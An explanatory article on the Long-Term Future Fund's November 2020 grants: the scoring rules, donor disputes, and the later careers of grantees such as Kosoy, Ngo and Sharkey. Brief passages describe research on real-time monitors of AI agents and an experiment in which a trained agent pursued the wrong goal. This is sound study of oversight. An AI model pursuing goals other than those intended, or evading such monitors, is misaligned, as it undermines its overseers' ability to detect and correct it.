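# The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2020 Grants

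## How was the round decided, and who received the money?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and grants them to projects meant to improve the long-run future, mainly by reducing catastrophic risks. It started in 2017 and is one of the EA Funds, which serve donors in the effective altruism (EA) community. Members of this community try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Most of the fund's money has gone to work on risks from advanced artificial intelligence.

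In November 2020 the fund committed up to about $505,000 to eleven projects. Ten came through its regular application round, and the managers decided on the eleventh separately, as an off-cycle grant. On 3 December the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) published a payout report listing the grants and the managers' reasons for each on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's discussion site.

Five volunteers chose the grants: Matt Wage, who chaired the fund, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Habryka worked on LessWrong, a discussion site. Gleave was a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, and Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies how AI is likely to develop. Gleave and Bergal had joined the fund recently. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, the managers had looked for people with strong backgrounds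 in AI safety and strategy because they expected more good applications in those areas, and because one manager, Alex Zhu, had left at the start of the year.

According to the same report, the managers planned to keep to small projects and individuals because individual donors cannot easily give money to a lone researcher, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the community, did little at that scale. The median grant in November was $40,000.

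### Scores and applications

Each manager scored each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact, and Gleave put the funding threshold at 2.5. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds and sometimes advised the managers, explained that the fund used the average score, so an excited minority could get a grant funded even if most of the committee would have turned it down.

If one manager scores an application at 5 and the other four each give it 2, the average is 2.6 and the grant is approved, although four of the five scored it below the threshold for funding. With one score of 5, the other four must still average about 1.9. If they all give it 1, the average is 1.8 and the application fails. A single −5 has more influence than a single 5, because the other four must then average nearly 4.4 for the grant to pass, which is close to a veto. Managers with a conflict of interest recused themselves. In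 the September round, Gleave took no part in the decision on the Berkeley centre where he studied, and neither did Bergal in the one on AI Impacts.

Bergal's most common reason for rejecting a serious application was that the project would do too little for the long-term future even if it went well. The second most common was doubt that the applicant could carry it out. Habryka mentioned applications that had plainly been sent to many funders at once, such as one from a local charity that wanted help getting people to recycle. Excluding the obvious rejections, the fund accepted between 15% and 30% of applications.

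According to the payout report, the fund received three times as many applications as in the previous round, and twice as many high-quality ones, as measured by average score. The managers guessed that better outreach explained most of the increase, particularly through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity. A few days later, Gleave reported that the round had produced more good applications (those scoring 2.0 or more) than any earlier round. But the number was only about 20–50% above the long-term trend, and good applications made up a smaller share of the total.

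These figures are consistent if the previous round had unusually few good applications. When applications triple and good ones only double, the share of good applications falls by a third. If double the previous round's number of good applications is 20–50% above trend, that round was 25–40% below trend. This assumes both counts used the same cut-off, and Gleave warned that scores from different rounds do not compare well.

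The $505,000 is also a poor measure of how much the managers might have wanted to fund. In the question session after the report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained that it generally funded anything above its bar, without explicitly considering how much money it had. One fund manager added that the committee had postponed two large decisions to the next round, and that several applicants had found money elsewhere just before they heard the fund's decision. The fund held about $315,000 after the payouts. The same manager's median guess was that it could spend $2 million over the following year without lowering the bar, which was $800,000 more than it had received in donations so far in 2020.

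Some applicants found other backers, which matters for the fund's counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. The fund prides itself on filling a gap, and it fills less of one when applicants can get money elsewhere.

### The eleven grants

The last column lists the manager who wrote up each grant. All five managers could score any grant, so the name indicates only who knew the grant best.

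| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Written up by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Ngo (off-cycle) | up to $150,000 | PhD on the analogy between the development of human intelligence and AGI | Bergal |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | Mathematical theory of AGI and its alignment | Habryka |
| David Bernard | up to $55,000 | How forecasts of an action's impact lose accuracy over time | Habryka |
| Lee Sharkey | $44,668 | Methods for monitoring the internal workings of AI agents as they run | Bergal |
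| Nuño Sempere | $41,337 | Independent research on forecasting and on the timing of philanthropy | Wage |
| Anonymous | up to $40,000 | Support for a PhD student in technical AI safety | Gleave |
| Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning (CaSPAR) | $32,660 | Workshops for science and mathematics students | Habryka |
| Nick Hollman | $24,000 | Long-term challenges of AI in the judiciary | Toner |
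| Mrinank Sharma | $9,798 | Living costs during research on COVID-19 restrictions | Bergal |
| Sam Clarke | $4,455 | Relocation for a research assistant's post on "mid-term AI impacts" | Toner |
| Maximilian Negele | $3,579 | How long institutions have lasted historically | Wage |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks people can do. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

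The ten regular grants add up to $355,497, and Ngo's grant brings the total to $505,497. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) page on the EA Funds site rounds this to $505,000 and gives the number of grantees as ten, but lists eleven. Most likely, the count covers only the regular round, while the total includes Ngo's grant. EA Funds dates the Ngo grant to August, three months before the others.

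Three of the amounts were maximums. Ngo and the anonymous student were applying to other funders and had agreed to return part of the money if they succeeded. Bernard had just taken a part-time job and might accept less than he had asked for. EA Funds later listed all three grants at the full amount, but this does not show whether any money was returned.

The three alignment researchers (Ngo, Kosoy and Sharkey) and the anonymous student received $334,668, or 66% of the total. Ngo and Kosoy alone received almost exactly half of the total. Another $99,916, about 20%, went to research on forecasting and philanthropy. The remaining 14% went to the Cambridge workshops, Hollman's legal project, Sharma's living costs and Clarke's move.

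### What readers disputed

The managers took questions on the EA Forum from 4 to 7 December. One reader in the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) session pointed out that all but one of the grants went to individuals, whereas the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the EA Funds, had just given only to organisations. Habryka replied that individuals had fewer other sources of funding, because Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000 and many donors disliked giving to individuals without a tax deduction. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which housed EA Funds at the time, had the legal structure to make such grants deductible, and the managers knew enough people to collect references quickly. Habryka thought much more of the LTFF's money would go to organisations if Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another longtermist funder, did not exist.

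Habryka also did not think five part-timers could judge the output of an organisation with a budget of $1 million a year well enough to keep funding it. Giving three organisations $500,000 each would have taken up nearly all the fund's annual spending.

Gleave agreed about the gap but was less keen on independent research as a long-term path. He estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year and still mentor new staff properly, while interest in the field had exploded. Grants to individuals would support talented people until the organisations caught up, which he expected in three to seven years, but he wanted a good reason why an applicant had no suitable organisation to join. Other managers worried more about bad incentives in academia and were more willing to fund people to work outside it. Linda Linsefors, a commenter who was helping to set up support for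 new AI safety researchers, objected that the founders of the existing safety organisations had managed without safety mentors. That is true, but it leaves out everyone who tried the same thing and failed.

The sharpest exchange was about AI and pandemics. At the top of its web page, the fund promised grants on catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics". A commenter posting as AnonymousEAForumAccount went through a spreadsheet of past grants and found that AI had received over half of all the money the fund had ever given. That was about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received $114,000 in five grants. Forecasting had received two and a half times as much as pandemics, and rationality training more than four times as much. The commenter estimated that Open Philanthropy, by comparison, spent about $1.50 on AI for every dollar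 on biosecurity. The fund did acknowledge that it had so far put AI first, but only about 1,500 words down the page.

Vollmer replied that the fund received few applications on pandemics, and that giving them less prominence on the page might reduce the number further. Gleave defended the opening sentence as a better guide to the fund's aims, since one outstanding biosecurity proposal could receive most of the money in a future round. Neither reply fully answers the complaint, which was about what donors would think they were funding. In a survey earlier that year, which the Long-Term Future Fund had reported in September, some donors said they had not expected so many AI grants. EA Funds had changed its donation form so that people had to choose a fund instead of accepting a default split.

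The shortage of applications is only part of the explanation. Gleave said elsewhere in the session that he was about equally excited by biosecurity and AI at the margin, and that the fund had received a reasonable number of biosecurity applications but accepted relatively few. Many proposed to raise awareness in a general way, which he thought was a poor approach because the details of such work matter so much. The commenter also asked why the managers' expertise was so heavily weighted towards AI if the two causes were equally promising. Vollmer agreed with many of the commenter's points and promised improvements, but didn't address that question. The November round contained no grant for preventing pandemics. It did fund one COVID-19 project, which the managers justified by its expected benefit to the career of a promising AI researcher.

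One donor thought the fund had grown too cautious and shied away from people its managers did not already know. Gleave answered that he saw the fund as close to risk-neutral, and that it received about twice as many complaints about recklessness as about timidity. It did hold back where a project might do real harm, because of the "unilateralist's curse": when many people could each take a step alone, the one who most overrates it is the one who acts. He estimated that this concern affected under 10% of decisions. Otherwise, he assumed that most projects do nothing for the long-term future, and he needed strong evidence to think a project was an exception. He conceded that this assumption was hard to test, because doing so would require finding out how the rejected projects would have turned out.

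Linch, a regular commenter, was slightly worried that none of the fund's 2020 grants looked obviously foolish to him. He argued that managers with private information and time to think should sometimes back things that a well-informed outsider finds odd. If they never do, they may be choosing grants because they can defend them in public. The fund's April 2019 grants had drawn a good deal of criticism on the forum, but Linch now thought that several of those he would have ranked among the most suspicious were good.

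People at the fund disagreed about this. Gleave saw real advantages in grants that outsiders could follow, since donors had good reason to give less to a fund they could not check. He said he voted on the fund's money almost as he would on his own. Habryka thought that pressure towards safer grants had lost the fund a lot of expected value, and it was one reason he had become less involved. Vollmer thought the fund was perhaps slightly too risk-averse and raised the possibility of splitting it in two, with one fund for easily explained grants and another for judgement calls. He also thought that some of the April 2019 grants had been bad. The averaging rule, which Vollmer had praised for empowering enthusiasts, helps unusual proposals less than it seems to. It can get a grant approved when the other managers consider it nearly good enough, but four colleagues are unlikely to think that of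 a truly strange proposal.

Monitoring was limited, and the managers were open about this. Recipients had to send CEA a progress report showing how they had spent the money. If they applied for a renewal, the managers evaluated their past work in detail. Otherwise, the managers looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or had gone notably well or badly. Gleave wanted something more systematic but said that carefully evaluating a very small grant can take more effort than it is worth. That reasoning clearly holds for Negele's $3,579 grant but is less convincing for Ngo's $150,000 grant.

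The managers also did not write down forecasts of what each grant would achieve. Habryka had tried this at LessWrong, where a useful set of forecasts took 5 to 10 hours to prepare, and he doubted that five rather disagreeable people would agree on what to measure. Another commenter wondered why they had to agree, since each manager could forecast whichever outcomes seemed sensible. Vollmer preferred to ask a trusted outsider after a year how excited they were about the grant, and to have the managers predict the answer beforehand. Gleave thought the managers' scores already served much of the same purpose, since someone could go back to the grants on which the scores had diverged most and check whether the enthusiasts had been right. The payout report does not include the scores, so outsiders cannot do this for the November round.

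### The fund after 2020

Wage and Toner left the committee soon after it decided the round, and Bergal became chair in February 2021. By its next payout report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021), the fund had a regular team of Bergal, Gleave and Habryka and was trying out temporary guest managers. It had made 27 grants worth $1,650,795 since November, more than the $1.4 million it had spent in all of 2020. It expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021.

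Bergal then replaced the three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, worth about $9.1 million, so the share of applicants it funded rose from 16% to 30%. The managers still worked part-time alongside other jobs and struggled to keep up. Some applicants with urgent deadlines got their answers too late. Bergal, who has since stepped down as chair, accepted a fair share of the blame for this.

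Because of the same workload, Bergal stopped requiring managers to write up their reasons for grants and moved the fund to a searchable grants database. She hoped managers would still publish explanations voluntarily, but few did. The fund also stopped requiring every recipient to accept a public report, so some of its later grants are not public. Bergal defended both changes as giving up public explanation to make more good grants, but acknowledged that others might reasonably weigh the two differently.

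## Why did the fund back three alignment researchers, and what did they produce?

Kosoy, Ngo and Sharkey received more than half of the round's money, but their proposals had little in common. Kosoy works on mathematical theory, Ngo wanted to do philosophy, and Sharkey had been studying models of the brain. The managers also backed them for different reasons. Bergal had read and admired Ngo's work, while Habryka relied largely on other researchers' judgment of Kosoy.

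### Vanessa Kosoy ($100,000)

Kosoy wanted to continue independent work on the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she first described in 2018. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals.

In the fund's report, Habryka called Kosoy's grant the one he was most excited about, but said he had not had the chance to understand the research agenda fully. He relied on strongly positive references from several independent researchers and from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute. Not all of them considered the agenda the best idea in the field, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that Kosoy should be funded.

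Habryka did know some of Kosoy's other work. He had learned from her research on quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the top one, and he admired her critiques of other people's papers. His enthusiasm was partly because he found it very hard to find technical researchers who excited him, as most people who tried to work on these problems made little progress. The references came from a small field whose members shared many of Kosoy's assumptions.

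Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) compares such a theory to the role theory plays in cryptography. With a good mathematical model, researchers could prove that a particular AI design is aligned under certain assumptions, and then concentrate on checking those assumptions. Experiments alone would not tell them whether a result still holds for a larger system or a different design. Kosoy acknowledges that a proof has limits, just as a secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

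#### Regret, and worlds the agent has not imagined

Much of the agenda concerns what an agent is guaranteed to learn. Theorists usually state such a guarantee as a regret bound. Regret is the reward the agent would have earned by acting optimally from the start, minus what it actually earned. If the best option gives an average reward of 0.6 per round and the agent earns 540 over 1,000 rounds, its regret is 60.

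A regret bound is an upper limit on regret that holds for every environment in some class, and its most important feature is how fast it grows with the number of rounds. If it grows with the square root of that number, 100 times as many rounds raise the limit only 10 times, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The regret of an agent that never learns from its mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

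Some classes of environment allow no useful bound. Suppose that in one possible world the left button leads to a permanently good state and the right button to a permanently bad one, and in another possible world the buttons are reversed. The agent has to press a button before it can find out which world it is in. Kosoy calls such irreversible mistakes traps and treats them as a separate unsolved problem.

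Even without traps, standard bounds usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Kosoy thinks a realistic agent cannot assume this, because its limited computing power restricts it to fairly simple hypotheses, and the world is more complicated than any of them. The world also contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes. A Bayesian agent in this position divides all its confidence among false hypotheses, and theorists can guarantee little about how well it will do.

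#### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, the best-known part of the agenda, deals with this by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what will happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, with no claim about which one applies. In the simplest version this is a credal set, which is closed and convex (any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set). The agent calculates each option's lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then chooses the option with the highest result.

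Suppose option A pays 1 with a probability known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and option B pays 0.4 for certain. In the worst case A is worth 0.2, so an agent following the worst-case rule picks B. A Bayesian has to settle on a single probability, and picks A if it is above 0.4 and B if it is below.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) applies the rule to an agent that chooses repeatedly and can learn. It describes the problem as a game against an adversary, who first fixes a true hypothesis that the learner does not know. In every round the learner picks an option, and the adversary then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option. Regret is the gap between the learner's reward and the best reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis, but not what the adversary would do, could guarantee.

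In the example, that guaranteed reward is 0.4 per round. Under a second hypothesis, A pays with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. If this is true, A guarantees 0.5, and a learner who always plays B falls 0.1 short of that every round. The learner therefore has to try A. If A's average payout drops clearly below 0.5, the learner can rule out the second hypothesis and switch to B. If A keeps paying about 0.55, the learner cannot tell which hypothesis is true, but this does no harm, because 0.55 is more than either guarantees.

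This standard can be too lenient. If the first hypothesis is true and A gives a reward of 0.6 every time, a learner who plays B for 1,000 rounds gets 400 instead of 600, yet has no regret by this definition. How much this matters depends on how wide the sets are. When a set contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as ordinary expected value.

The full theory goes beyond credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that each element has an offset as well as a probabilistic part. Kosoy's 2023 account also lists a dynamically consistent update rule, which means that new observations give the agent no reason to abandon a plan that was best when the agent made it.

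#### What Kosoy produced

In 2023, Kosoy described the work that remained, so the later work can be judged against that account. Kosoy listed a forthcoming analysis of regret in "bandit" problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, as a gambler does with slot machines. Kosoy then proposed extending the analysis to full reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the agent faces next, and finding out how much computation the learning would take.

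The bandit analysis became a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gave an algorithm and proved an upper bound on its regret for certain natural classes of hypotheses, and lower bounds for some special cases. In 2025, Alexander Appel and Kosoy published regret bounds for a broader framework at the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue in the field. According to Kosoy and Pathak, the framework covers a basic form of reinforcement learning, but the 2025 paper does not deal with computing time.

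Kosoy and Pathak addressed the problem of computing time themselves, for a special case of the bandit problem. Their learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and plays the option with the best worst case in that set. When results fall outside the set, the learner enlarges it. Because the set starts small, the learner overrates options at first, but it needs few corrections.

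In the first version, the learner played an option a fixed number of times before checking the results, and regret grew with the number of rounds to the power 2/3. The improved version checks after every play and moves on as soon as the results stray too far. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is close to the best possible. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000. The authors gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found the improvement.

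They also found that the positive result does not extend far beyond their special case, in which the possible outcomes fill a ball. If the outcomes instead fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), finding the best option is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known, so an efficient general method very probably does not exist. In another example, choosing the best option is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still intractable.

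This is solid progress on two of the questions Kosoy had listed, though a long way from a theory of AGI. Kosoy and Pathak call their paper a small step. In a bandit problem the same options come up every round, so the traps Kosoy worries about never arise. In her 2023 account, she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment but much less sure that it would do so in time, and she said that most of the work still lay ahead.

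Pathak has also questioned one of the agenda's starting points. He accepted that a learner cannot simulate something more complex than itself, but was unsure when learning requires an exact simulation. The question is fair, because a person can predict that a chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. If rough models are usually enough, the problem that infra-Bayesianism addresses may matter less in practice than in theory.

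Kosoy has put a good deal of effort into bringing in other people. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit, announced a prize for work on the agenda. Kosoy recorded lectures for students she supervised in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to a February 2025 call for interest in a mentorship programme and a January 2026 call for mentorship applicants.

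It is harder to say how much of this is due to the fund. The 2026 paper lists two other backers, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. In the fund's question session, Habryka had said he liked the idea of the fund working somewhat like a venture investor, with other funders stepping in once a project was established. Kosoy's career since 2020 fits that description. In 2023, when Bergal announced she was stepping down as chair, she named seven public grantees whose grants stood out to her as great. Kosoy was the only one from the November 2020 round. Bergal didn't give reasons for her individual choices, and she made the list before the thesis and the two later papers appeared.

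### Richard Ngo (up to $150,000)

Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He wanted to spend three years on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, studying the analogy between the development of human intelligence and that of AGI.

In his application, Ngo argued that most beliefs about future AI systems, such as that they will be generally intelligent and pursue large-scale goals, rest on loose analogies with humans. Early arguments that AI could be dangerous had often treated an AI as maximising a mathematical utility function, but several critics, including Ngo, thought this formalism did not fit. He hoped cognitive science and the study of evolution would supply less precise but more useful concepts for predicting how an AGI would behave.

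His example of good work in this style was a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on mesa-optimisation, which occurs when training produces a system that pursues its own goals, and these may differ from the goal of the training. Evolution, for instance, selected humans for having descendants, but many people use contraception. Ngo pointed out that a significant number of safety researchers now considered this the hardest part of alignment, although until very recently they had no name for it.

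Bergal agreed with Ngo's reasoning. She thought his report *AGI Safety from First Principles* was the best explanation she knew of why AGI might threaten humanity's existence. She wanted him to work on the philosophy of AI full-time, but if he stayed at DeepMind, he would mostly do engineering. She mentioned no doubts about the project, although it was the largest commitment of the round.

#### The missed deadline

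Ngo had applied to Cambridge after the normal funding deadline, so the university could not pay for him that year. Without the grant he would have had to wait a year to start.

The reason he lacked funding matters because of an argument Gleave made a few months later in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. Gleave was often reluctant to pay for PhDs because of what economists call adverse selection. Good candidates can usually get money from governments, universities or their supervisors, so the people who apply to the fund will disproportionately be those whom other funders have turned down.

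For illustration, suppose 100 strong and 100 weak candidates apply for university money, and the universities fund 80 of the strong ones and 20 of the weak ones. Only 20 of the 100 people left over are strong, so a manager who picked one at random would have a 20% chance of getting a strong candidate, compared with 50% in the original group.

Gleave made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a PhD on AI safety. Elders was not eligible for most funding in the UK, and the deadlines for the rest had passed. No committee had rejected him in favour of other candidates, so his lack of funding was only weak evidence about his ability. He later received five PhD offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge.

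Gleave did not discuss Ngo, but the same reasoning applies to him. Ngo did not lose the competition, because he missed the deadline and never took part. Bergal also had plenty of direct evidence of how good Ngo was.

However, a missed deadline also weakens the case for a grant, because a strong candidate who is merely late can probably get university funding the following year. The grant may only let them start earlier. Gleave expected that when the fund had supported someone's PhD, it had most often just brought the start forward, without changing the person's long-term career.

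#### What happened to the PhD

Ngo left his PhD in 2021, after a year, to work on AI governance at OpenAI, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022. The early start that the grant paid for was therefore his only year of the PhD.

Ngo later told the physicist Steve Hsu that the philosophy of machine learning was barely a field at the time, so the year was "mostly just me poking around at things I found interesting". Since joining DeepMind, he had been asking what people mean by AGI and what the arguments about existential risk are based on. He realised there that everyone was more confused about these questions than he had expected.

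At OpenAI, Ngo worked as an in-house futurist on the governance team and was largely free to choose his topics. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, also credits him with designing AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that introduces newcomers to the field. He released a paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, in August 2022, after he had left Cambridge. He told Wiblin that his alignment work at OpenAI continued what he had been doing at DeepMind, so it is hard to credit the paper to the year the fund paid for.

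Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes his message to colleagues, in which he wrote that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He planned to do mostly independent research.

The grant was meant to cover three years of tuition and living costs. If these costs were about the same each year, his year at Cambridge used up to $50,000 and left up to $100,000. It is unclear whether he returned any of the money, or whether the fund paid for the two years he did not study.

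Ngo later became a donor himself. His *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) lists about $460,000 in gifts, including $360,000 of his own money, which he could give because he had sold some of his OpenAI shares. The list includes $100,000 for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. He chose Lightcone largely because he respected Habryka's judgement.

The grant failed as funding for a doctorate. But Bergal had argued for it mainly as a way to move Ngo out of engineering and into the philosophy of AI, and she got much of what she wanted. He has worked on these questions ever since. He might well have done so without the grant, because he was already dissatisfied with the field's answers and OpenAI was willing to pay him to look for better ones.

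### Lee Sharkey ($44,668)

Sharkey asked for money to spend the year before a planned PhD studying ways to monitor an AI agent's internal processes while it is running. He would first review the literature and then try to improve the most promising methods.

The idea has much in common with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Interpretability researchers can spend months analysing a finished network, but a monitor has to work while the agent is acting, quickly enough for someone to step in. A good monitor would raise the alarm if the agent's internal activity showed that it was preparing to do something unwanted, even if its actions so far looked harmless.

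Sharkey had taken a master's degree in neural systems and computation at ETH Zurich, where he worked with Valerio Mante. Mante was studying recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, as models of the brain, and used dynamical systems analysis to understand them. In this analysis, researchers treat the network's state as a point moving through a space with many dimensions. They look for places where the point settles or slows down, and use these to work out what the network is computing.

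Bergal was not sure that this method would scale to real-time monitoring. She did not explain why, but one likely reason is that the analysis works best when a network's activity follows a few simple patterns, which is much less likely in a large general-purpose system. She backed Sharkey anyway because she found his preliminary work on a related question interesting and thought he would benefit from his academic contacts. She also showed the proposal to several AI safety researchers, including some who worked on interpretability, and they found the direction potentially promising.

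Sharkey later became a well-known interpretability researcher. He co-wrote a paper on goal misgeneralisation, presented in 2022, with Lauro Langosco, David Krueger and others. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far end. They could not have told from its behaviour during training that it was pursuing the wrong goal, which is a good argument for studying a model's internals.

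In 2023 he co-authored an early paper on using sparse autoencoders to interpret language models. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time, many of which people can recognise. That year he also helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and he later joined the interpretability company Goodfire.

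All of this came after the grant, but that does not show that the grant paid for any of it. The paper on goal misgeneralisation is the most likely of these to have been funded by it, because a first version appeared in May 2021, when Sharkey's year of independent research was probably under way. The work on sparse autoencoders is closer to what he had proposed, since a monitor needs a way to read a model's internal activity, but it came more than two years later and used a different method from the one Bergal had doubted.

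## Why did the fund pay for careers, training and legal work?

The managers made five of the grants, worth $110,913 in total or about 22% of the round, mainly to support a person's career or a young institution rather than a particular piece of research. Much of this was field-building, which brings people into a research field or helps them stay in it. Such grants can take years to produce results, and by then it is hard to tell how much the money contributed.

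### An anonymous PhD student (up to $40,000)

Gleave recommended a grant for a PhD student in technical AI safety whose university salary was so low that it interfered with their research. The student could not afford a new laptop, for example, and Gleave thought the lack of money also increased the risk of burnout. He thought the student had a strong record in technical AI research and was clearly interested in working on safety in the long term.

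The student strongly preferred not to have a personal public report, so the fund made its first anonymous grant. The fund's managers acknowledged that this made it harder for donors to hold them to account. All five voted for the grant and none had a conflict of interest. They also asked Rohin Shah, a well-known AI safety researcher outside the fund, to review it. Shah thought it was clearly good enough to fund. His main worry was that the student might not work on safety after graduating, but he considered this a fairly minor risk.

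Shah had ties to the fund's managers, however. He had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Gleave studied, and Bergal wrote for the newsletter he ran. In such a small field, the managers would have struggled to find a qualified reviewer whom none of them knew. His review was useful for checking the student's ability, but less useful for checking whether the managers shared the blind spots of their own circle.

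#### What an extra hour of research costs

In November, Gleave did not estimate how much research the money would buy, but he made such an estimate in the fund's May 2021 report for a grant he recommended to another anonymous PhD student. That student had a stipend of about $21,000 a year and planned to spend the grant on things like home office equipment, a cleaner, and meal replacements to save time on cooking.

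Gleave guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would buy 2 to 8 additional hours of productive work a week. Over a 50-week year, that is 100 to 400 hours, or $200 to $50 an hour. He would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, would weakly favour paying $100, and leaned against paying $200. By this standard, a typical student has to gain about four hours a week for the grant to be worthwhile.

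He added that the price he would pay could be four times higher or lower, depending on the person. If a student's time is worth $400 an hour, even two extra hours a week justify the money. If it is worth $25, the student would have to gain 16 hours a week, twice Gleave's most optimistic guess. The calculation therefore depends mostly on the managers' opinion of the student, which donors cannot check when the grant is anonymous.

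Gleave would pay slightly more to help existing researchers than to add new ones. He preferred ten people who each produce 1.1 units of research to eleven who each produce one, although the total is the same. His reasons were that people in a larger field spend more time communicating, and that a field's reputation depends partly on its average member. But someone already doing a PhD will probably stay in the field anyway, so he thought money could in principle make more difference by getting someone into a PhD.

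The same reasoning applies to the November student, whose grant would buy 400 hours at $100 each. The student's name is not public, so nobody outside the fund can check whether the grant bought those hours or whether Shah's worry came true.

#### Privacy and accountability

The managers asked readers whether they should make more anonymous grants. One commenter strongly supported this, provided that someone outside the fund reviewed the grants. The commenter argued that graduate students do not necessarily benefit when people know they are well funded, and that without anonymous grants, some might look for less publicized funding to work on other topics, or leave research. The commenter had received one grant from the fund and applied for another, but did not personally want anonymous funding.

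The fund made two more anonymous grants in its next round. For one of them, worth $33,000, it again asked an outsider for an opinion. This was Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who thought the grant looked "pretty solid". Evan Hubinger, the guest manager who wrote up that grant, said the fund would agree to anonymity only if the applicant gave a compelling reason.

When EA Funds later made public reports optional, a manager explained in a forum thread that several people had not applied because they did not want their grants reported publicly. For example, some feared for their job prospects, or wanted money for mental health support and preferred to keep that private. A donor asked whether the fund could at least publish the kinds of private grants it made and how much it spent on each, without naming anyone. The donor doubted that paying for mental health support was the best way to improve the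 long-term future, and wanted to know if the fund was doing it. The manager liked the suggestion but thought grantees should be able to opt out of being listed even under a broad category.

The disagreement grew sharper after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. Some commenters thought the collapse showed why donors should not simply trust an organisation with their money. A new head of EA Funds replied that private funders now paid for the private grants, and that people who did not trust the managers' judgement might prefer to give elsewhere. Another commenter pointed out that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, recommended funds like these to "most people", and that most people cannot assess the managers.

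The November grant was a reasonable compromise. The student kept their privacy, and donors learned the amount, the purpose, the managers' reasons and the reviewer's main doubt, which is more than the donor in the later thread was asking for.

### Mrinank Sharma ($9,798)

Sharma was in the first year of a PhD in machine learning at Oxford, where he ran the AI safety group. The COVID-19 response team at Imperial College London had invited him to help estimate what happens when governments lift restrictions and then bring them back. The grant covered his living costs while he took a break from his studies.

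Bergal wanted to support the career of a promising safety researcher, and had heard that COVID-19 work was an unusually good way to build credibility in machine learning at the time. She did not expect the research itself to do much for the long-term future. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had already selected one of Sharma's COVID-19 papers for a spotlight talk. Bergal was generally reluctant to pay for work that funders with a near-term focus might support, but the opportunity would not last long and she knew of no such funder who could act in time. Fast Grants, which funded pandemic research quickly, had paused applications.

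#### The second wave

Sharma had another paper under review when Bergal wrote her report. It was probably *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann et al., 2020), which came out on 15 December. Sharma had done that work before the grant.

The grant most likely helped to pay for a later paper, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021). Its subject matches his proposal, since European governments had lifted many restrictions in the summer of 2020 and reimposed them in the autumn. Several of the co-authors worked at Imperial. The data on restrictions run until 9 January 2021, and Sharma and colleagues posted a first version on 26 March, so they were working on it in the months after the grant.

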